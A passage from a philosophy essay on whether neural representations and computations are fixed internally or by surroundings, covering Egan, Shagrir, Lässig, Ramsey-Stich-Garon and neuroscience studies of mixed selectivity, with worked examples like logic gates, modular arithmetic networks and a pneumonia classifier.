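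Edgedow isn't a narrow content either. On a third planet, a duplicate of Visua might track something that is neither an edge nor a shadow, and the author would have to broaden the category again. An internalist could start with the broadest category, anything that could put the mechanism into that state, but that would bring back the disjunction problem.

### Egan's division between theory and gloss

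Egan concludes that edges, shadows and edgedows don't belong in the theory proper, which assigns the mechanism only *mathematical* content. Its inputs represent numbers and its outputs the values of a function. If someone installed the same mechanism in an ear, it would still compute the same function, though it would no longer help anyone to see. This argument assumes that the function a system computes doesn't depend on its surroundings, which some philosophers dispute.

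Her other main example is a theory of how people reach for objects. According to part of this theory, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the target at (7, 4), the result is (5, 3), which is how far the hand has to move in each direction. A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure lie in relation to his home port can use the same subtraction to set a course. So you can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a system is reaching for an object or setting a ship's course.

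In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan (2018) argues that the theory proper includes the function, the procedure for computing it, the structures involved and the processes that operate on them. It also includes relevant facts about the surroundings, such as that zero-crossings usually coincide with the boundaries of objects. She thinks these are enough to explain both success and occasional failure. She calls the claim that a structure represents an edge an intentional gloss, which scientists add to connect the mathematics with the question they began with, such as how people see edges. They choose the gloss partly for convenience, because many different things stand in the right sort of relation to the structure.

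Egan and Noam Chomsky agree that talk of content is not part of a scientific theory proper. Chomsky regards such talk as loose and informal, but Egan insists that it has an explanatory role, because without it nobody could see that the mathematics answers a question about vision. Her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, moves closer to Chomsky's view. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Egan predicts that a naturalistic explanation of our abilities will eventually do without the notion of content. Chirimuuta objects that the notion can still be legitimate outside scientists' models, even if their talk of representation commits them to very little.

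In *Replies to Critics* (2009), by contrast, Stich answers a question from Egan by saying that he now thinks content has a role in scientific psychology, though with some reservations. Researchers who study biased reasoning, or how children come to understand other minds, talk about beliefs all the time, and their fields are flourishing. He had once assumed that all serious psychology would turn into computational theories, but it hasn't.

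Stich also suggests that content in computational theories may differ from everyday content. His example is Mrs. T, based on a real woman who lost her memory in old age. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether assassinated people die. Stich thinks we would no longer say that she believed McKinley was assassinated. But a scientist modelling her visual system would assign its states the same contents as before her illness. If he is right, the claim that unit 41 represents dogs could still be useful to a researcher who finds the everyday notion of belief too vague for explaining a network.

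### Face cells and the case for content

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that content is part of the theory proper. He accepts two conditions he finds in Egan's work: scientists must use content to tell one kind of state from another, and something other than convenience must determine what the content is. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of how monkeys recognise faces meets both.

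Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces. From these, they worked out 25 dimensions that captured most of the variation in shape, the first of which combined hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 described appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture and colour. They could describe any face as a list of 50 numbers, **x**, and they generated new faces by choosing the numbers at random. They recorded how strongly individual brain cells fired in macaques looking at these faces.

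Each cell's response was roughly a dot product, **a** · **x** = *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*₅₀*x*₅₀, where the list **a**, called the cell's axis, describes how much each dimension affects that cell. On average, a cell responded to about six dimensions. Cells in one group of brain areas responded mainly to shape, and cells in another area responded mainly to appearance. From the responses of about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct, with high accuracy, the face a monkey was looking at.

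Heemskerk argues that both types of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. But this depends on what counts as the same function. Suppose a face has just two numbers, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with the axis (1, 0) responds with 3, and a cell with the axis (0, 1) responds with 5. Both cells multiply and add, but they give different results for the same face, so in the ordinary mathematical sense they compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that the numbers in each axis depend on which aspects of the face the cell responds to, not on any mathematical principle. That seems right, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what a system's states vary with in its surroundings.

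Heemskerk answers that there are far too many such facts. For example, faces usually come with hands, but hands play no part in recognising faces. To narrow the facts down, he proposes that a state's content is limited by what earlier parts of the system can detect and what later parts can *decode*, or recover from the state. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter can use the neuron's firing rate to tell the two colours apart, but the rest of the brain can't. The difference between the colours is therefore not part of what the neuron represents for that brain. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when a probe reads out something that the later layers never use. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mostly showed what *they* could decode, and that their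 suggestion that the brain does the same needs more testing.

This is probably the best part of Heemskerk's case, because it relies on facts about the system rather than the scientist's convenience. But it doesn't help with duplicates. The shape cells and the appearance cells differ internally because they have different axes, whereas what a network's later layers can decode is the same in every duplicate. Heemskerk also imagines that faces become flat but each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells come to respond to the sounds. He argues that the monkey would then either fail to recognise faces or recognise them by a different method, so the system would change along with the content. But this requires the cells to respond to different inputs, and Visua and Twin Visua are the same throughout.

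### Finding the vehicles

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies criticise Egan on different grounds. Egan treats vehicles as real parts of the system and content as a gloss. Mace and Roskies argue that neuroscientists can't find the vehicles without first making assumptions about content. Researchers look for signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as a feature of an image on a screen. If the correlation is weak, they may reconsider what the signal represents, or whether the vehicle is a single cell, a group of cells or the timing of the firing.

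In research on Othello-GPT, for example, Nanda and colleagues had to replace the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" before their linear probes worked. They needed the right idea about what the network represented to find the vehicles of that content.

This shows that researchers need content to do their work, but it is less clear that the finished explanation has to include it. Once researchers have the directions, they can describe how the network multiplies and adds along them without mentioning discs. Mace and Roskies allow that such a purely computational account may eventually be possible, but they think it would be arbitrary to leave out of the theory something scientists relied on throughout. Whether it is arbitrary depends on whether the theory is supposed to describe only the system or also how people came to understand it.

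### A classifier in a new hospital

Much of this dispute becomes easier to follow if we separate how a network produces an output from why the output is right. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The hospital's portable X-ray machine leaves a faint band at the edge of each image. Staff use this machine for patients who are too ill to walk, many of whom have pneumonia, and the classifier has learned to output "pneumonia" whenever it detects the band. A second hospital with the same kind of machine installs a copy of the classifier with exactly the same weights, but its staff use the portable machine whenever the main X-ray room is busy. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each hospital.

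| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, band on the image | 90 | 10 |
| Pneumonia, no band | 10 | 90 |
| No pneumonia, band on the image | 45 | 90 |
| No pneumonia, no band | 855 | 810 |
| Correct answers | 945 | 820 |

The copy finds only 10 of the 100 cases of pneumonia, while the original found 90. But each output comes about in the same way at both hospitals. The band raises the activation of a certain unit, which pushes the output towards "pneumonia". A researcher who wants to explain only how the outputs come about can ignore everything outside the network, as Stich and Fodor recommended.

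The fall from 94.5% to 82% needs a different explanation. The classifier's accuracy at a hospital is the sum of *P*(*x*, *y*) over all the cases in which *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for image *x*, *y* is the correct diagnosis, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a patient there has that image and that diagnosis. The function *f* is the same at both hospitals, so comparing the two copies' weights would not reveal the cause. The whole difference comes from *P*, which depends on the patients and on how the staff use the machine.

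This explanation mentions the surroundings but doesn't say what the unit represents. If training history fixes content, perhaps the unit represents pneumonia at both hospitals and is often wrong at the second. If the present surroundings fix it, the unit may have stopped representing pneumonia when the copy was installed. Heemskerk's limits favour the view that the unit represents the band, because the network can't detect pneumonia without it. The unit is then right every time, and the mistake is to treat the band as a sign of illness. People who held these three views would still predict the same outputs and give the same reason for the fall in accuracy. Egan would say they are choosing between glosses, and that doctors will naturally prefer one about pneumonia.

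Knowing why the answers were right at the first hospital also helps the second hospital fix the problem. Its engineers could retrain the classifier on images without the band, which would change the weights. Or its staff could use the portable machine for the same sorts of patients as the first hospital does, which would raise accuracy back to about 94.5% without changing any weights.

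## Does what a network computes depend on how its inputs and outputs are read?

Egan's division between theory and gloss assumes that a system computes the same mathematical function wherever it is. If so, a researcher who can't say whether a state represents an edge or a shadow can at least say which function the system computes. Some philosophers reject this assumption, and their main examples are very simple electronic components.

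### One gate, two functions

A logic gate turns two input voltages into one output voltage. Suppose a gate's output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high voltages stand for 1 and low voltages for 0, the gate computes AND, whose result is 1 only if both inputs are 1. But if low voltages stand for 1 and high voltages for 0, the same gate computes OR, whose result is 1 if at least one input is 1.

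| Voltages | AND (high is 1) | OR (low is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, credits this kind of example to Ned Block and Mark Sprevak, and connects such a gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm. In a version adapted to the gate above, one robot's sensors each send a high voltage when pressed, and its arm moves when the gate's output is high, so the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed. In another robot, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage and the arm moves when the output is low, so pressing either sensor is enough. It is natural to explain the first arm's movements by saying its gate computes AND, and the second's by saying its gate computes OR, although the gates are identical.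 Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side, determines which function each gate computes.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the relevant outside facts are about causes, not about what represents what. She argues that once we know how the gate responds to each pair of voltages, nothing about its computation is left to settle. This seems right about the arms. An engineer could predict how both move from the wiring and the left-hand column of the table, without deciding whether any voltage represents pressure. But it is awkward for Egan's own view, because she includes mathematical content in the theory proper. If the gate's responses to voltages settle everything about its computation, then "AND" and "OR" look like glosses, just as "edge" and "shadow" do.

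### Which differences count

The two readings of this gate differ only in which voltage counts as 1 and which counts as 0. Shagrir (2022) gives a harder case in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. The gate has three voltage levels, and high always counts as 1 and low always counts as 0. The table gives its output for each pair of inputs.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | low | medium | medium |
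| **Medium** | medium | medium | medium |
| **High** | medium | medium | high |

If we count low and medium as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we count medium and high as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR. This raises the question of which physical differences count as differences in the computation. The same question comes up whenever a researcher describes a unit in a neural network as "on" or "off", since someone has to decide whether an activation of 3 counts as on.

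Shagrir uses such gates in an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A physical system can implement several logical structures at once.
2. When we say what the system computes, we may count only one of them, the one relevant to its task.
3. So something must determine which one counts.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

Suppose the gate is part of a sensor, and that low represents apples while medium and high both represent oranges. Then the sensor computes OR. If it moves to surroundings where medium also represents apples, it computes AND. The function depends only on which levels represent the same thing, so if low comes to represent red things and the other two levels green things, the sensor still computes OR.

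This makes it possible for duplicates to compute different functions. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, a 2001 paper that contains an earlier version of the argument, Shagrir borrows an example from Martin Davies. In the example, one part of the human visual system uses the differences between the two eyes' images to work out how far away things are. Some remote creatures have a physically identical part in their auditory system, which works out properties of sounds. Shagrir thinks the two parts could perform different computations. But he stresses that his argument doesn't assume any particular theory of content. If content is narrow, the two parts have the same content, and the argument gives no reason to say they compute different things.

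The fourth step is the most doubtful. Gualtiero Piccinini replies that a system's connections can select which function the gate computes, without any appeal to content. For instance, if only a high output moves an arm, the gate computes AND. Shagrir answers that a medium output might move the arm a little. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which is the original problem again. That is a fair reply, but appeals to content face the same problem. If a medium output represents small oranges and a high output represents large ones, we still have to decide whether those are the same content.

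### A network that adds or multiplies

The next example is an illustration, but researchers have trained larger networks that work in much the same way. Arithmetic "mod 7" keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so 2 × 6 = 12 becomes 5. Raising 3 to the powers 0 to 5 gives each of the numbers from 1 to 6 exactly once:

| Power | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

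You can multiply two numbers in the bottom row by adding the exponents above them and taking the number below the sum. The addition is mod 6, because 3⁶ is 1 mod 7 and so the powers of 3 repeat every six steps. For 2 × 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The number below 5 is 5, which matches 2 × 6 = 12, since 12 is 5 mod 7. Every multiplication of nonzero numbers mod 7 matches an addition mod 6 in this way.

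Suppose a network has learned to add mod 6. It has six input units for the first number, six for the second, and six output units. When someone switches on the units for 2 and 3, the output unit for 5 has the highest activation. If we relabel the units in each group from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the network multiplies mod 7 without any change to its weights. The problem 2 × 6 now switches on the same units that 2 + 3 did, so every hidden activation is the same. Do the hidden states represent a sum or a product?

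Looking at how the network gets its answers doesn't show whether it is adding or multiplying. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that transformers trained on modular addition place the inputs on circles and add their angles. Other training settings can produce a different mechanism. The simplest version for mod 6 puts the number *n* at 60*n* degrees. Then 2 is at 120 degrees and 3 is at 180, and these add up to 300 degrees, the position of 5. With the multiplication labels, 300 degrees is instead the position of the product of the relabeled inputs.

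Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found this mechanism in a one-layer transformer that had learned to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 mod 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,544 possible pairs and eventually got all the others right. Earlier work had suggested that multiplication networks are much messier inside than addition networks, where the activations of many units rise and fall in a regular wave as the input increases. When Nguyen ordered the inputs by the power of 3 that produces them, the waves appeared in the multiplication network too. In this order, 496 of the 512 hidden units had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in numerical order. About 80% of training runs with different random starts produced this mechanism. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already given weights that solve the multiplication task using the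 same powers.

Nguyen concludes that the transformer reduces multiplication to addition, which is a natural description if we read its inputs as numbers to be multiplied. But if we relabelled its inputs and outputs by their exponents, the same network would add mod 112, and it wouldn't be reducing one operation to another. The network receives each number as a separate token, so the usual order of the numbers isn't part of it.

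A hidden state's role in the computation alone doesn't determine what it represents. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a hidden state can inherit its content from its role, but they assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. A hidden state with the same role represents a sum if the inputs are numbers to be added and a product if they are numbers to be multiplied.

### Three answers

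If surroundings help to fix content, the network could represent products because it is connected to a program that sends it multiplication problems and uses the answers. A duplicate connected to a program that sends it addition problems would represent sums. Training history could also determine which of the two a network represents, as it might for dogs and twin dogs. On Shagrir's view, though, both networks might still count as performing the same computation, because replacing every sum with the matching product doesn't change which states have the same content.

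Others say that the network computes only what the two tasks have in common. It combines six states that form a cycle, and "sum" and "product" are just two ways people use the result. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, takes this view of gates. He points out that if you put the gate described above in the same circuit as its mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low, you can easily tell them apart without deciding which is AND. He thinks this is enough to say what they compute.

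This answer is attractive for the six-number network because the shared structure covers everything the network does with its inputs. It is less attractive for Shagrir's three-level gate. If engineers build one adding machine from three-level gates and another from ordinary gates, Dewhurst has to say that the machines perform different computations, even though both add. He accepts this, and says that they still share an algorithm. But he admits that the view might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, since they always differ physically in some way. One could avoid this implication by letting experts decide which differences matter. Shagrir objects that scientists already explain abilities such as edge detection by citing a function, and don't withdraw the explanation when they find finer structure underneath.

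Curtis-Trudel offers a third answer in *The Determinacy of Computation*. A physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a given labelling scheme, but it may have a different one relative to another scheme. Similarly, a train passenger has a definite speed relative to the train and a different one relative to the ground. The network really does multiply relative to one set of labels and add relative to the other. The same is true of every duplicate, so duplicates never differ in what they compute relative to a given set of labels. On this view, people who disagree about what the network "really" computes would have different labels in mind.

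### Richmond's computational externalism

Richmond argues in *Computational Externalism* that a system's surroundings help determine its computational structure, meaning which parts of its causal machinery belong in a description of the computation. His argument doesn't depend on what any state represents.

Richmond starts with a toy visual system in which unit A responds to violet light, unit B responds to infrared, and an output unit fires if A/2 − B is greater than 0. The animal's cornea blocks infrared, so B is never active, and the output unit fires whenever A is active. Richmond thinks it is plausible that B plays no part in the computation. Then the animal evolves a cornea that lets infrared through. If A and B both have an activation of 1, the total is now −0.5, and the output unit doesn't fire. B has become part of the computation, although the circuit behind the cornea is the same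 as before.

Something similar has happened to real monkeys. Male squirrel monkeys have only two kinds of cone cell for seeing colour. In 2009, Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to give some of them a third kind, and the monkeys soon distinguished colours they had previously confused. Most researchers think this happened too quickly for the circuits behind the cones to have been rewired. These circuits had received signals from only one kind of cone, and now they compared signals from two. Richmond knows of no scientist who says the circuits had been subtracting one kind of cone's activity from itself all along, though one could describe them that way.

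An internalist can point out that the cornea and the retina are parts of the animal, so each animal did change internally. Richmond agrees, so he rejects supervenience as a test of internalism. He asks instead whether the *reasons* for describing the computation one way rather than another involve the surroundings. He also distinguishes a narrow externalism, on which a system's computational structure depends partly on its present surroundings, from a broad one, on which it also depends on any other surroundings that the system might occupy or that interest scientists. Richmond finds the broad kind more plausible, since scientists want a theory that covers an animal's responses to all sorts of stimuli.

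Broad externalism is compatible with the internal-difference requirement as applied to computation. Moving a system doesn't change its computational structure, because the description already covers its other possible surroundings. For the same reason, broad externalism gives no reason to choose sums over products. The six-number network could be connected to either kind of program, so sums and products would both count.

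Richmond applies his view to AI, arguing that researchers must study a network's data and tasks to find its computational structure. He thinks examining a language model's vectors wouldn't be enough to show that it uses a model of the world. This is good advice on any of these views, but a critic could treat the data and tasks only as evidence of the structure. They might help researchers notice a structure that was already in the weights, as listing the inputs by powers of 3 did for Nguyen.

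### Content from a web of relations

An internalist might reply that gates and cycles of six numbers are too simple to be a fair test. Almost anything with a few parts matches many subjects, but a large network has a great many internal relations, and perhaps only one subject fits them all. Similarly, a subway map matches the subway in its pattern of connections, though its lines look nothing like tunnels. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers accounts of this kind for language models and favours a version on which the system must also exploit the match.

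In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tested whether relations inside a network can reveal what its units represent. He is interested in consciousness. A computer can decode the same string of bits as a picture or as music, but he argues that the brain state of someone seeing a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. He defines the ambiguity of a representation as H(*I*|*R*), the average number of bits still needed to identify the interpretation *I* given the representation *R*. If a unit is equally likely to stand for any of the ten digits, its ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and if *R* determines the digit, the ambiguity is 0.

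Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 1,000 random starts for each training method. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit. He shuffled these units and removed their labels. He then made a table of similarities by comparing the weights leading into each unit with those leading into each of the others. You might expect the units for 4 and 9, for example, to be fairly similar because the digits look alike.

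To recover the labels, he averaged the tables of five networks whose output units he had kept in order. For each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orders of the output units and chose the one whose table best matched this average. In a second experiment, he shuffled the 784 input units, one for each pixel, and trained another network to use similar tables to estimate a pixel's distance from the centre of the image. He scored the estimates with R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average distance.

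| How the network was trained | Digits identified (chance: 10%) | R² for distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 0.695 |
| Standard method | 38.3% | 0.844 |
| Untrained | 12.0% | −0.008 |

Dropout is a training method that switches off hidden units at random, in this case 20% at a time. Networks trained with and without it were about equally good at recognising digits, so a network's performance is a poor guide to how ambiguous its units are. For the standard networks, an accuracy of 38.3% guarantees only that the relations remove about 12% of the original 3.32 bits. It isn't clear why dropout made the digits easier to identify but the pixels harder.

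These results are impressive because the shuffled weights contain no labels. But the five reference networks did have labels, and without them Lässig would have had only a table of similarities among ten anonymous units, with no way to match the units to digits. He considers the objection that his method relies on an outside decoder, and replies that it reveals a structure in the networks rather than imposing one. The matching also worked well between networks with different hidden layers, which is good evidence that the structure is real. However, the method shows only that a unit in one network has the same role as a unit in another, and Lässig needed the reference labels to know that the role belongs to the digit 3, for example.

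He also acknowledges that he measured H(*I*|*R*, *C*), where the context *C* includes the dataset, the architecture and the sort of thing the units represent. He doesn't think this is a fundamental limitation, partly because another decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy whether a dropout network had learned digits or clothing. But that decoder had only two options and had trained on examples of both. It couldn't have ruled out a third subject with the same relations as the digits, just as multiplication mod 7 has the same relations as addition mod 6.

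### When more than one labelling fits

Even if you know the subject, the relations may not determine every label. Lässig repeated the matching with only some of the output units of his dropout networks. With two units, he identified them correctly 50% of the time, which is chance, because the single similarity between them stays the same when their labels are swapped. The results improved steadily as he added units.

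Larger structures can also have symmetries, which are relabellings that leave every relation unchanged. When adding mod 6, you can replace each number *n* with −*n*. This swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, and leaves 0 and 3 alone. Every correct sum stays correct. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 5 + 5 = 4, which is right because 10 divided by 6 leaves a remainder of 4. So the relations among the units of an adding network don't determine which unit stands for 1 and which stands for 5.

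We can apply Lässig's measure to this case. Suppose you know that a network either adds mod 6 or multiplies mod 7, and that each number has the same label as an input and as an output. Two labellings fit addition and two fit multiplication. If all four are equally likely, the ambiguity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Larger structures can have more symmetries, and so more labellings that fit. Addition mod 112, which matches the task Nguyen's transformer learned, has 48 labellings that fit equally well. That leaves about 5.6 bits of ambiguity even when you know the task is addition.

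The weights of a trained network are rarely as symmetrical as its task. For example, the unit for 1 might have slightly larger weights than the unit for 5. But if the unit for 5 has the larger weights after another training run, the difference doesn't indicate which number a unit stands for. In Nguyen's experiments, the frequencies the transformer relied on varied between runs in a similar way.

*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (Doherty and Dewhurst 2022) discusses a more radical worry, which Doherty had raised earlier. If a computational state is only a place in a structure, and swapping 0 and 1 preserves the structure, then 0 and 1 seem to be the same state. Mathematicians face a similar puzzle about *i* and −*i*, the two square roots of −1, since swapping them preserves every algebraic relation among the complex numbers. The worry seems exaggerated for the gate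 at the start of this section. One low input makes its output low, but one high input isn't enough to make its output high, so the two voltages have different roles. The worry fits a NOT gate better, because its output is always the opposite of its input, and that remains true when the voltages are swapped.

Doherty and Dewhurst draw on the mathematician David Hilbert to reply that two things can have exactly the same structural role and still be two things. For example, an otherwise empty universe could contain two identical spheres that no description could distinguish. If that is right, a network's internal relations can guarantee that two of its states have different contents without determining which state has which. In the adding network, the units for 1 and 5 have to stand for different numbers, because combining 1 with itself gives a different result from combining 5 with itself.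 Someone who knows that the network adds needs only one label to work out which unit stands for which number, but that label has to come from outside the network. If you know which unit stands for 1, you can find the unit for 2 by adding 1 to itself, then the unit for 3 by adding 1 again, and so on around the cycle.

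## Must two contents have separate vehicles inside the network?

The network that adds mod 6 has a separate input and output unit for each number. But a hidden unit usually helps to process many different things, and each of those things involves many units. If a network can represent two things at once without having a separate part for each, it isn't obvious how the two representations could differ internally.

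### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used a very small network to raise this problem. They trained Network A to judge ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature attributed to it. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

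Everything Network A learned is in its 68 weights and five constants, and none of these is dedicated to "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they could not identify any part that stored the extra sentence. Older models of memory, by contrast, stored each fact as a labelled node with links to other nodes, so a researcher could delete one fact without changing the rest.

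We usually think of beliefs as separate in this way. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Or suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether Network A used "Dogs have paws" when it judged "Dogs have fur". They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, then eliminativism about beliefs is true, meaning that beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't. They leave open whether human memory does work like that.

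The two networks are less of a problem for the internal-difference requirement than for beliefs. Network B stores one more sentence than Network A and also differs from it internally, but individual sentences don't correspond to individual parts of the networks.

### Looking for a hidden division

Critics suggested several places where the sentences might be separate after all, including the pattern of activations. "Dogs have fur" sets Network A's hidden units to 21, 75, 73 and 12, which is a point in a four-dimensional space, and each of the other sentences has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but Network A is at the point for "Dogs have fur" only while it is processing that sentence. A simpler problem is that "Cats have gills" also has a point, even though the network classifies that sentence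 as false. So the point seems to represent the sentence being processed, whether or not the network classifies it as true.

Another suggestion is that the belief is the network's *disposition* to go to that point. A disposition lasts even when nothing triggers it, as a sugar cube stays soluble when there is no water nearby. But the same weights produce all of Network A's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one disposition to contribute to an inference while another stays idle. Clouseau's beliefs can work this way, since he might rely on his belief about the train without using his belief about the hotel.

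They admit that the weights could contain a hidden code that keeps the sentences separate, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who understood the system could still erase just that sentence.

Even a tiny network can have such a code. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights are 0.5. It gives 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, −1). To change the second answer to 1, we can add 0.5 to *w*₁ and subtract 0.5 from *w*₂, so that the weights become 1 and 0. Both weights have changed, but the answer for (1, 1) is still 1. The new answer is stored in a direction in the space of possible weights, rather than in either weight alone, and moving along that direction doesn't change the other answer.

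This works perfectly because the two inputs are at right angles. Network A's inputs overlap because every sentence about dogs begins with the same eight digits. Changing one answer would therefore tend to change others. The overlap is also useful. Network A correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though its training had included neither. A memory that stored each sentence separately would have had no entry for either. So it may be a mistake to expect a network that generalises to keep its sentences completely separate.

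Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to a different step in the argument. A representation may still have effects even if it has no discrete part of the network to itself. The pressure in a tyre is spread over all the air inside, but it still holds up the car. Egan also mentions a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, that spreads its representations over many units but allows a single representation to be added or deleted. If that is right, representations can be spread out without being inseparable, and Ramsey and colleagues needed to show that they are inseparable.

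### Motion and colour in the same cells

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain cells. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that researchers now routinely assign several contents to one neural state. In their simplest example, the activity of two neurons depends on two features of the world, *X* and *Y*:

*n*₁ = *X*/2 + *Y*/2 and *n*₂ = *X*/2 − *Y*/2

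| *X* | *Y* | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₁ + *n*₂ | *n*₁ − *n*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The first neuron is at 4 in both rows, so you can't work out *X* from it alone. But the sum of the two neurons is always *X*, and the difference is always *Y*. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity to a feature from invariance to others. Each neuron here is sensitive to both features, while the sum is sensitive to *X* and invariant to *Y*.

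Hacohen and Vishne's main evidence is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Two macaques watched moving dots, some red and some green, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. They answered by looking at one of two targets. Most of the cells recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. In the activity of the whole population, however, motion and colour corresponded to roughly perpendicular directions. Researchers could read both from the same cells on the same trials, even though the monkey had to report only one.

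Hacohen and Vishne treat the state of the whole population as one vehicle that represents both motion and colour. They then argue that representation is exclusive. A state that represents red is wrong whenever anything else produces it, so it represents *only* red. They compare this to marriage, where someone can have two legal spouses only if each marriage is valid in a different country. Likewise, a state can have two contents only relative to two different things, such as two functions that it evolved to perform. But both functions exist in nature, and nothing in nature chooses one and excludes the other. Researchers choose one when they concentrate on it, so Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the content of neural representations depends partly on researchers' interests.

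There is probably more than one vehicle here. Hacohen and Vishne themselves point out that the population can misrepresent one feature while still representing the other correctly, because their directions are perpendicular. We would expect this if two vehicles shared the same cells.

The argument about exclusivity is also weaker than it looks. If Maria is your wife under Norwegian law, that is true whether or not anyone is thinking about Norway. Similarly, a state could represent motion relative to one function and colour relative to another without anyone choosing between them. Researchers' interests would determine only which of these facts they write about.

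### Counting vehicles that share their cells

Burnston (2020), in *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience*, uses the same experiment to criticise Shea. Burnston agrees that representations have real physical vehicles. But on Burnston's reading, Shea also thinks that distinct contents belong to distinct parts of the system, and that these parts interact in the order of an algorithm's steps. Shea describes the monkeys' prefrontal cortex as having one vehicle for the cue and another that varies along two dimensions, one for motion and one for colour, and says the system uses these vehicles to produce a further one that drives the eye movement.

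Burnston thinks this division is arbitrary. Motion and colour could just as well have a vehicle each, or share a single three-dimensional vehicle with the cue. Most of the cells respond to more than one of these variables, so their responses don't favour one division over another. The division into stages is no better supported, since at every moment the population has some position along the directions for motion, colour, cue and choice.

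Burnston's other case is how monkeys choose between rewards. According to one model, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the value of each option and send signals to other cells that represent the value of the chosen one. Hunt and colleagues found in 2015 that the apparent signal for chosen value could be explained by how quickly activity rose across the population. In 2016, Rich and Wallis taught monkeys that four pictures went with different rewards, then offered them two at a time. The population's activity switched back and forth between the patterns for the two pictures. It switched more often when the rewards were close in value, and the monkeys took longer to choose on trials with more switches. Burnston concludes that the whole population moves gradually towards a choice, rather than comparing the values at a separate stage.

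He proposes a different way to count vehicles. A system has distinct vehicles for motion and colour if changes in motion and changes in colour have distinct effects on how its activity develops, and if these effects enable it to perform its task. The vehicles may share all their cells.

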